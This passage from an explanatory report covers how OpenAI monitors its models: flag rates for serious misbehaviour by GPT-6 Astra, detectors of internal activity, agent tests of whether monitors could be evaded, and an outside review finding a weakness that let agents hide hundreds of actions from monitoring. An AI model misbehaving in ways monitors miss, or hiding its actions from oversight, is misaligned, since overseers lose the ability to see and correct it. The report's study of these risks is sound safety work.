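Lower monitorability also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation with over 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor caught 90% of serious misbehaviour by both models, misbehaviour fell by half. If it caught 90% of Sol's but only 45% of Astra's, there was no improvement. The second case is probably too pessimistic, since Astra had no instruction to hide anything in ordinary work. To rule it out, OpenAI would need to count misbehaviour without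 relying on the same monitor.

The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August goes beyond written reasoning and includes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity. Its agents' attacks on the repaired systems in September also tested, to some extent, whether agents could hide from its monitors. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding, which does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

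On 22 October, Redwood Research and METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported on an outside review they had carried out earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says they found several further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

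OpenAI now says that developers should have to document why a leading model is safe to train before they continue any reinforcement learning run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September), OpenAI models this documentation on the structured arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, while admitting that AI cannot yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The document would have to argue that no serious failure is hidden, which is harder than listing the failures already found and fixed.
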